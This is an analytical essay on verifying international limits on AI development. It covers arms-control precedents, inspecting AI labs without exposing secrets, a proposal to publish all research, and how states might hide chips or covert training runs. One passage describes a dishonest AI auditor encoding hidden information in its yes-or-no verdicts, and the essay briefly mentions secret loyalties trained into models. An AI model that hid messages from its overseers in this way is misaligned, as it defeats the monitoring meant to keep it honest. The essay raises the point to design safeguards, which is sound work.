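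The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, until inspections ended in 2001. Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

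Negotiators limited what these inspectors could see. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which closely resembled it and left the Votkinsk plant in sealed canisters. To tell the two apart, American inspectors could measure the canisters and X-ray part of some missiles, but they had no right to study the rest. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so inspectors could watch the destruction without seeing the most sensitive parts.

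START, signed in July 1991 and in force from December 1994 to December 2009, limited long-range weapons. Its verification rules ran to about 500 pages, according to the Oxford report. Each side could make up to ten inspections a year to check that missiles carried no more warheads than declared. The host could cover the warheads before opening the front of the missile to inspectors, who then counted the covered shapes. New START kept this approach, and the two countries carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and early 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them and Russia never let them resume.

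START's rules on missile flight tests come closer to sharing a research log. Missiles broadcast measurements such as acceleration and fuel use during these tests, and the treaty generally barred the two sides from encrypting the signals and required them to exchange recordings. The data revealed engineering information about each other's missiles, so rivals have sometimes accepted that kind of exposure. But the treaty specified the data narrowly, and New START cut the exchange to at most five launches a year for each side.

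The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, addresses a problem more like AI's, because ordinary chemical plants hold valuable secrets and could also make weapons. It lets a member demand a challenge inspection of almost any site in another member state. The host must admit the inspectors but may negotiate how much they see, an arrangement called managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking for certain banned substances. It can also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

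Managed access helped make the convention acceptable, but its strongest form remains untested because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Hosts also have up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, which is long enough to stop a computing job and delete some of its records.

These methods work because inspectors can often check the fact they need without seeing the secrets around it. They can count ten covered cones on a missile as ten warheads without looking inside. A chemical test can show that nerve agent is absent without identifying the plant's other products. But in an AI company's research log, the entries that show what a job was for also describe what the researchers tried. If the company hides those entries, the inspector can no longer tell permitted work from forbidden work. Logging off the computers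 is a routine precaution during a chemical plant inspection, but it would prevent most of a whole-lab inspection at an AI company.

The comparison holds much better for hardware. The Oxford report says an inspector checking an AI data centre's layout, number of chips and their connections is very unlikely to notice anything else highly sensitive. It advises states to keep military equipment out of these buildings so that this remains true. Verifying a full pause would therefore expose few secrets, since inspectors can do it largely by counting chips and confirming that they are off. Verifying limits on automated research would expose far more, because it requires somebody to read the research.

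### Limiting what an inspector takes away

The simplest safeguard is to let inspectors read but not copy. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. For tests of a model's abilities, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could watch the company's own researchers instead of receiving the model, though they would still need enough access to be sure that the company was testing the right model. Reading rooms protect weights and large data sets well but do little to protect ideas that an inspector can remember.

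Rules for inspectors might limit what they pass on to rival states. The Oxford report suggests forbidding them to work for any state or major AI company for some years after their term. They could also see the most sensitive material early in their term, then do less sensitive work while what they remember goes out of date. At the extreme, inspectors would live in sealed sites for years, but the report considers this unworkable in most circumstances. Keeping secrets is hard even when no rival states are involved. A METR staff member writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that during METR's first embedded exercise, one employee had to avoid showing what he knew in meetings with his own manager for three weeks.

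The auditors could instead come from a neutral country. They would examine the records and tell both governments only whether the company had complied. In the Oxford report, an assessor in a sealed building sends out a single yes or no for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Neutral auditors would have to know a great deal about frontier AI, and they would become obvious targets for both countries' spies. The two governments would also have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, the coalition's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so a neutral inspector would protect no secrets from either of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, has a duty to protect commercial and industrial secrets that it learns through inspections.

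Erasing an AI auditor's memory would remove what it had read, but a dishonest auditor could still hide information in the report it sends out. Even yes-or-no verdicts could be used this way. A hundred a day for a year make 36,500 bits, enough for about 750 words of text. That is too little to smuggle out a large model but enough to describe a training method. The host would therefore need to inspect the auditor's software and control the order in which it delivers its verdicts.

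A machine that both sides trust, such as the jointly verified data centre, could instead answer narrow questions agreed in advance. Asking "Did any job above 1 million chip-hours update a model's weights without approval?" would have caught Northfield while revealing almost nothing else. However, negotiators must think of the right questions. METR had the same difficulty when it sent companies a questionnaire about their risks and had to justify each question in advance. A friend of the METR staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

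A company could also protect its secrets by handing over sealed records that inspectors open only months later, when the methods are less valuable. But with a 90-day delay, Northfield's 40-day run would have finished seven weeks before inspectors opened its records.

Combining safeguards looks more promising than relying on any single one. Machines could answer the routine questions, and people would read records only when an answer raised suspicion, which is roughly the role the Oxford report proposes for human assessors. In the earlier example, where an AI reader flagged 1,089 of 100,000 jobs, a rival's inspectors would read about 1% of the company's jobs instead of any they liked. The flagged jobs might include some of the company's most valuable work, because new methods look unusual. Still, a government would find it easier to expose those jobs than to open every log.

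### Publishing everything

The central proposal of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario is "total research transparency", under which companies would publish nearly all of their algorithms, code and experiments. A rival's inspectors could then learn little that was not already public. The plan would keep most customer conversations private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that serving customers is different from research.

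The supplement *ai 2040 transparency plan* describes an arrangement in which companies would do all frontier training in data centres watched by both governments. One database would hold model weights and other dangerous material, which no human could view directly. Another would hold the code, the instructions given to AI systems and their written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, and whatever left the site would go into a public archive. Outsiders could also buy computing time at the data centres to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

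To keep the weights from leaking, the plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second and auctions the bandwidth. At that speed, sending 2 terabytes would take 23 days. A thief who used 1% of the link for hidden data would need more than six years, and everything he sent would be in a public archive where others could examine it.

The project prefers publication to secret audits for several reasons. Outside scientists could check whether a company's safety arguments were sound, and anyone trying to cheat could not easily predict what thousands of strangers would look for in the logs. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could read them immediately. Publication would also make it harder to train secret loyalties into a model.

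The supplement very roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements, and stresses that the estimates do not come from security experts. With full publication, about 67% would leak, since some progress lies in data that would stay secret. About 47% would leak if researchers and auditors worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and about 14% if nobody could leave or send messages out. If the United States were eight months ahead, half of that lead came from better methods, and that half shrank in proportion to the leaks, the country would lose 2.7 months of its lead under full publication and 1.9 under the middle arrangement. Careful auditing would therefore preserve only about three and a half weeks more of the lead than publishing nearly everything. The comparison rests on guesses, but it suggests that governments may overestimate the secrecy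 they would keep by rejecting publication.

The METR staff member finds the idea very attractive because outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which information will matter, but also calls it "a very tall order" because it would all but wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The staff member expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors. The supplement concedes that leading companies and much of the American executive branch would probably oppose the plan, and that if companies had to publish their results, they might avoid research that could make their models look bad.

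In the discussion of *ai 2040 plan a*, one commenter objects that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Inspection would spread such techniques far less widely, because an inspector reports to one rival government, while publication also reaches every other government and any criminal group with enough chips. The commenter also thinks the plan would discourage research less than *ai 2040 plan a* suggests, because whoever discovers a method can still use it first. To address the leaks, the AI Futures Project proposes slowing the discovery of new algorithms so that there are fewer to misuse.

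Publishing the information also doesn't settle what the two governments should do with it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes wider public knowledge of how companies train AI, but criticizes the plan for having no decision-making procedures. If Chinese officials read about an American experiment and want it stopped, they still need a rule for settling the dispute.

Another commenter argues that people this uncertain should prefer plans they can amend later, and nobody can make a published algorithm secret again. Inspectors' memories pose the same problem on a smaller scale. An agreement could therefore start with chip counts and narrow questions, and open the research logs only if those checks prove too weak. That order would reveal the fewest secrets before either side knows whether the other will stay in the deal, but it would delay the checks that are most needed for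 limits on automated research.

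## Could a state hide a project from the inspectors?

Inspectors can count chips without learning many secrets, but they can count only the chips they know about. At Northfield, the Chinese inspector found the secret training run because it used machines in a building she could enter. If the American army had trained the same model at an undeclared base, Northfield's logs would have been accurate, and she could have read every one without finding a breach.

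The frontier companies hold only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the computing power of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs may have used less than half of that. If the world total was equivalent to 20 million H100s, inspectors with complete access to all five labs would have seen little more than a third of it. Cloud providers, other businesses, universities and governments held the rest.

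A state that wants to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to beat. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret runs at known companies but only 20% of those elsewhere, a cheating state would go elsewhere and face about a 20% chance of being caught. Anyone who proposes auditors therefore also has to explain how to account for the world's chips. Choussat and Khoja briefly propose making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, comparing these with the chips at declared projects, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution.

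### Why track chips before buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, advises governments to rely mainly on tracking chips and to search for secret data centres as a supplement. A state trying to avoid notice could spread its chips across many sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and in 2023 about 500 data centres worldwide could already supply more than 10 megawatts. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. According to the report, training across many sites will probably become practical, and a government could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more than training in one place.

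Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, other kinds of computing used more than 80% of the industry's electricity. Some sites run classified government networks, so a demand to inspect every large data centre would cause disputes over buildings that contain no AI chips. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on specialised machines that a government would struggle to build in secret. According to the report, looking for buildings could still work if the only dangerous clusters were those with more than about 50,000 chips.

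### Balancing the account

Inspectors have to start counting chips at the factory, because a factory could hide some by understating how many work. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 silicon wafers a year, each with room for 60 large AI chips, and reports that 40% of the chips work, or 2.4 million. If 50% actually work, it has made 3 million, and 600,000 could leave the factory unrecorded. Inspectors therefore have to count both the working chips and the rejects, and watch the factory destroy the rejects. They can also compare the total with sales of the special memory that AI chips need, which only a handful of companies make.

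Sales records show who first bought each chip. After that sale, owners would have to register where their chips are and report every resale, move and breakdown. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips by serial number. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Cameras at the exits would show whether anyone removed chips after the inspection.

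A physical count cannot reveal chips that never entered the register, so inspectors also have to compare the register with production records. Suppose those records show worldwide output of 20.6 million H100 equivalents. Owners declare 19.9 million and prove that another 400,000 have broken down, which leaves 300,000 unexplained. If the production total could be wrong by 2%, the real gap could be anywhere from zero to just over 700,000. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with AI systems, points out that a person still has to decide whether such an anomaly is a mistake or a sign of cheating.

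The number of AI chips a state holds when an agreement begins would be the hardest figure to establish. Millions of chips are already in use, and nobody has kept a central register of them. A state could also buy chips through intermediaries beforehand, or report working chips as scrap. The MIRI report recommends that governments start tracking chips and their resale well before they need the results.

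### Satellites, paperwork and electricity

Satellite images and public documents can reveal chips that are missing from the register, but such a search can also miss a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* compiled public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that this covered only 10–20% of what existed, though most of the owners were probably not trying to hide anything. An intelligence agency would do better, but it would also face owners who were trying to hide their chips.

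Public documents sometimes reveal a state's computing projects, but a state would presumably publish no tenders for a project it wanted to hide from treaty inspectors. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for about three dozen data centres in western China. Most of the restricted chips would go to a single compound in Xinjiang. The documents showed plans rather than installed chips, and The Decoder adds that Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralised procurement. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and reports that the military is acquiring advanced American chips.

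A hidden project's electricity use could also give it away. At the MIRI report's figure of 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 300,000 H100s need 360 megawatts, the output of a sizeable power station. Analysts would have a good chance of noticing that load at one new site. If the state divided the chips among 60 existing data centres, each would draw only 6 megawatts more, which could pass for ordinary growth. A state could also generate the power on site. *AI 2040* considers a covert Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, but says it would probably fail. Power use will also become a weaker clue over time. Chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as they did a year earlier, so after three years the same hidden capacity would need only about a quarter of the electricity.

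### How large a hidden training run could be

The size of a possible hidden run is the total number of chips in the world multiplied by the share that is undeclared, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the running time.

As an illustration, take a world stock of 20 million H100 equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, implies that the world would pass that number in early 2026, so the true figure may now be higher. Suppose 1.5% of the stock, or 300,000 chips, is undeclared, and one party holds all of it. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation:

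300,000 × 8,640,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^27 FLOP

That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It is also about 70 times the size of Northfield's run and 1,000 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Undeclared share of 20 million | Chips | Run of 100 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 24 megawatts |
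| 0.5% | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 120 megawatts |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 360 megawatts |

The result could be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second with shorter, 8-bit numbers, and a run that used them throughout would be about twice as large. But the result also assumes the worst case, in which one party holds every undeclared chip. If ten owners had 30,000 each and did not cooperate, none could exceed 10^26 FLOP in the same time. A country with a tenth of the world's chips would have to hide 15% of its own stock to hide 1.5% of the world's, and its companies would probably notice.

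The 1.5% comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account of the *AI 2040* scenario by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. He writes that the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the scenario's own estimate, in which the group gives an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. Alexander's figure is slightly above the top of that range. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side competently.

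The commenter also quotes a median of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before any chance of detection. This figure is for a later world in which compute has grown about tenfold. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. That figure describes where chips are today and doesn't guarantee that a state would declare them.

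How much a hidden run of this size would matter depends on how fast the declared projects are advancing. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project could not keep pace with the declared ones, and according to Astral Codex Ten, his group calculates that hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. But in the scenario, the declared projects keep advancing with far more compute. If a strict pause stopped them, even a slow covert project could eventually overtake them.

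### Smuggled chips, home-made chips and smaller runs

The smuggling of American chips into China shows how quickly sales records become unreliable for locating chips. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip.

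Investigators can prove much less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, enough to buy only a few hundred chips. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose owners are hard to identify and may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, enough to buy about 90,000 chips at the same price, but the imports alone don't show that any chips went to China.

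Smuggling mostly hides where chips are, since the producers' records still show that they exist. If inspectors in Malaysia could not find 50,000 chips that a local company had bought, they would still know how many were missing and where they were last known to be. An amnesty could reduce the number of missing chips, because China might declare smuggled chips at the start of an agreement if it could keep them and nobody would be punished.

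Chips that China makes itself are harder to account for, because the records come from the state under suspicion. Production is small so far. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If China concealed a third of that, the hidden chips would equal more than 1% of Nvidia's output, which is significant compared with an estimate of 1.5%. Hiding chips would worsen a likely shortage, because Chinese developers could not use the chips in a secret site. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judges that Chinese production is unlikely to meet the country's growing demand for AI chips.

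Better algorithms are a more serious problem for chip accounting in the long run. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, after three years a developer could match the 10^27 FLOP run with about 11,000 chips instead of 300,000. Those chips would draw around 13 megawatts and make up less than 0.06% of the 20 million in the example, a gap too small for any plausible audit to rule out.

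One commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to find a learning algorithm that makes a superhuman system possible on modest hardware. Another asks how a deal could survive if both governments knew such an algorithm, since each could run it secretly. Alexander agrees that deals without trust become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough for such a system. Baker and colleagues likewise think that verification cannot hold back a given level of capability indefinitely. They suggest using verification to oversee the newest systems while governments prepare defences.

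### People who know about the project

People working on a secret project might reveal it. Suppose each member has a 0.5% chance per year of telling the other side. With 500 members, there is a 92% chance that at least one does so within a year. With 50, the chance is only 22%. If AI agents did more of the engineering, fewer people would know the secret.

Anyone who reports to a foreign inspector also takes a serious risk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

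Baker and colleagues say that designers of an agreement have to find a way to protect whistleblowers from their own state. They propose narrow, non-public programmes that would let staff report breaches of the agreement confidentially without giving them a general right to disclose state secrets. This limit might also make the programmes easier for a government to accept. They say it is unclear how effective such programmes would be.

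Routine interviews could give informants some cover. If inspectors speak privately with 200 randomly selected technicians, the host cannot easily tell which of them revealed something. In 2002 the UN Security Council allowed weapons inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and bring their families out. But many of the scientists refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, presumably because they feared what their government would assume about a private conversation.

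Researchers can also give a secret project away by dropping out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. An intelligence agency could notice if 100 leading AI researchers stopped publishing and changed their addresses. The MIRI report considers tracking such people promising but warns that it raises concerns about their privacy and their country's sovereignty.

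IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute on their own, which would also help before any agreement exists. But Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence hard to verify. China and other governments would have little reason to believe an American accusation based on an intercepted call they could not hear.

### Classified sites

When Choussat and Khoja's proposal appeared on an online forum, one reader objected that security officials would keep classified projects out of its reach, since inspectors could not ask to enter sites they did not know about. The reply was that chip accounting could ensure that secret sites held too few chips to matter. The reader doubted that this would work without inspections, especially where inspectors had to distinguish research from inference. The reply to this was that locating large amounts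 of compute would be relatively easy because chip factories are so hard to hide.

The reply is persuasive about sites full of missing chips. If the account shows that at most 20,000 chips are unexplained, no secret base can contain 300,000. The reply is much less persuasive about chips that a defence ministry admits to owning. A ministry could declare 200,000 chips, say it uses them to analyse satellite photographs, and refuse to let anyone see the work. The account would balance, but inspectors would still not know whether the chips were training a forbidden model.

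An agreement could limit how many chips each side may keep in closed sites, but with even 10,000 exempt chips, a state could perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, 35 times the limit in the draft treaty. Inspectors might instead stay outside a closed site, measure the electricity entering it and restrict its outside connections. The MIRI report recommends avoiding the problem by keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. Governments that already run AI on classified networks would then have to move some of that work or leave it outside the agreement.

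### When a state refuses access

According to the same reply, when inspectors can see a site but not enter it, a rival does not have to learn what the chips are doing, because the refusal itself justifies pressure, including sabotage. The argument was based on nuclear enrichment, where plants are hard to hide and states coerce governments that turn inspectors away. Baker and colleagues also note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

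The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with the problem of hidden projects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains that states declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check those accounts with measurements and surveillance. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb, partly at the same complex. The inspectors discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the war. The agency then gained wider powers through Additional Protocols, under which states also declare certain related sites that hold no nuclear material.

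Analysis of declared material can expose undeclared activity. In 1992 the agency's analysis of North Korean plutonium did not match the country's declaration. When the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear treaty. Other governments could infer from the refusal that something was probably wrong, but years of pressure and negotiation did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

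Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow did come to light, but only years after construction began. An opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed Fordow in 2009. A 100-day training run could finish long before a search that slow succeeded, even if the state first needed six months to install the chips.

The use of force can also end inspections. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An AI agreement that relies on threats of sabotage could fail in the same way. If each side expects the other to use the register of chip locations to choose targets, it has a reason to leave some chips off. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations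 of their nuclear bases despite this danger. However, neither country had agreed that the other could attack a base after a dispute over access.

A state may also refuse access for reasons unrelated to AI, for example because the building houses codebreakers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of the chips in question, and partial penalties. If each step took 30 days, a suspected 100-day run would be almost over before inspectors could demand a pause. An agreement could instead require the host to switch off disputed chips within a day or two and settle the dispute later. That works only for sites that inspectors have found, and halting the supply of new chips would leave existing hidden ones running.

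### What would narrow the dispute

A census in one willing country would show how well chip accounting works. Nvidia and other producers would provide their sales records, and inspectors would try to find every chip. If they could account for all but 0.2% of the chips, the same accuracy across a stock of 20 million would leave 40,000 unaccounted for, enough for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If they could not account for 5% even with everyone's cooperation, the estimate of 98.5% would look far too optimistic for a state that was trying to cheat.

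The search for hidden sites needs a separate test. A friendly government could place five clusters of 5,000 chips in ordinary data centres and challenge foreign analysts to find them using satellite images, trade records and electricity data. The analysts would also have to identify which of their suspected sites were innocent. Developers could train a large model across the same clusters and publish how much extra time it took. If the analysts found four of the five within two months and training took ten times as long as usual, a state would have a poor chance of finishing a model in secret. If they found one after a year and training took only 30% longer, inspectors would have to rely on a whistleblower.
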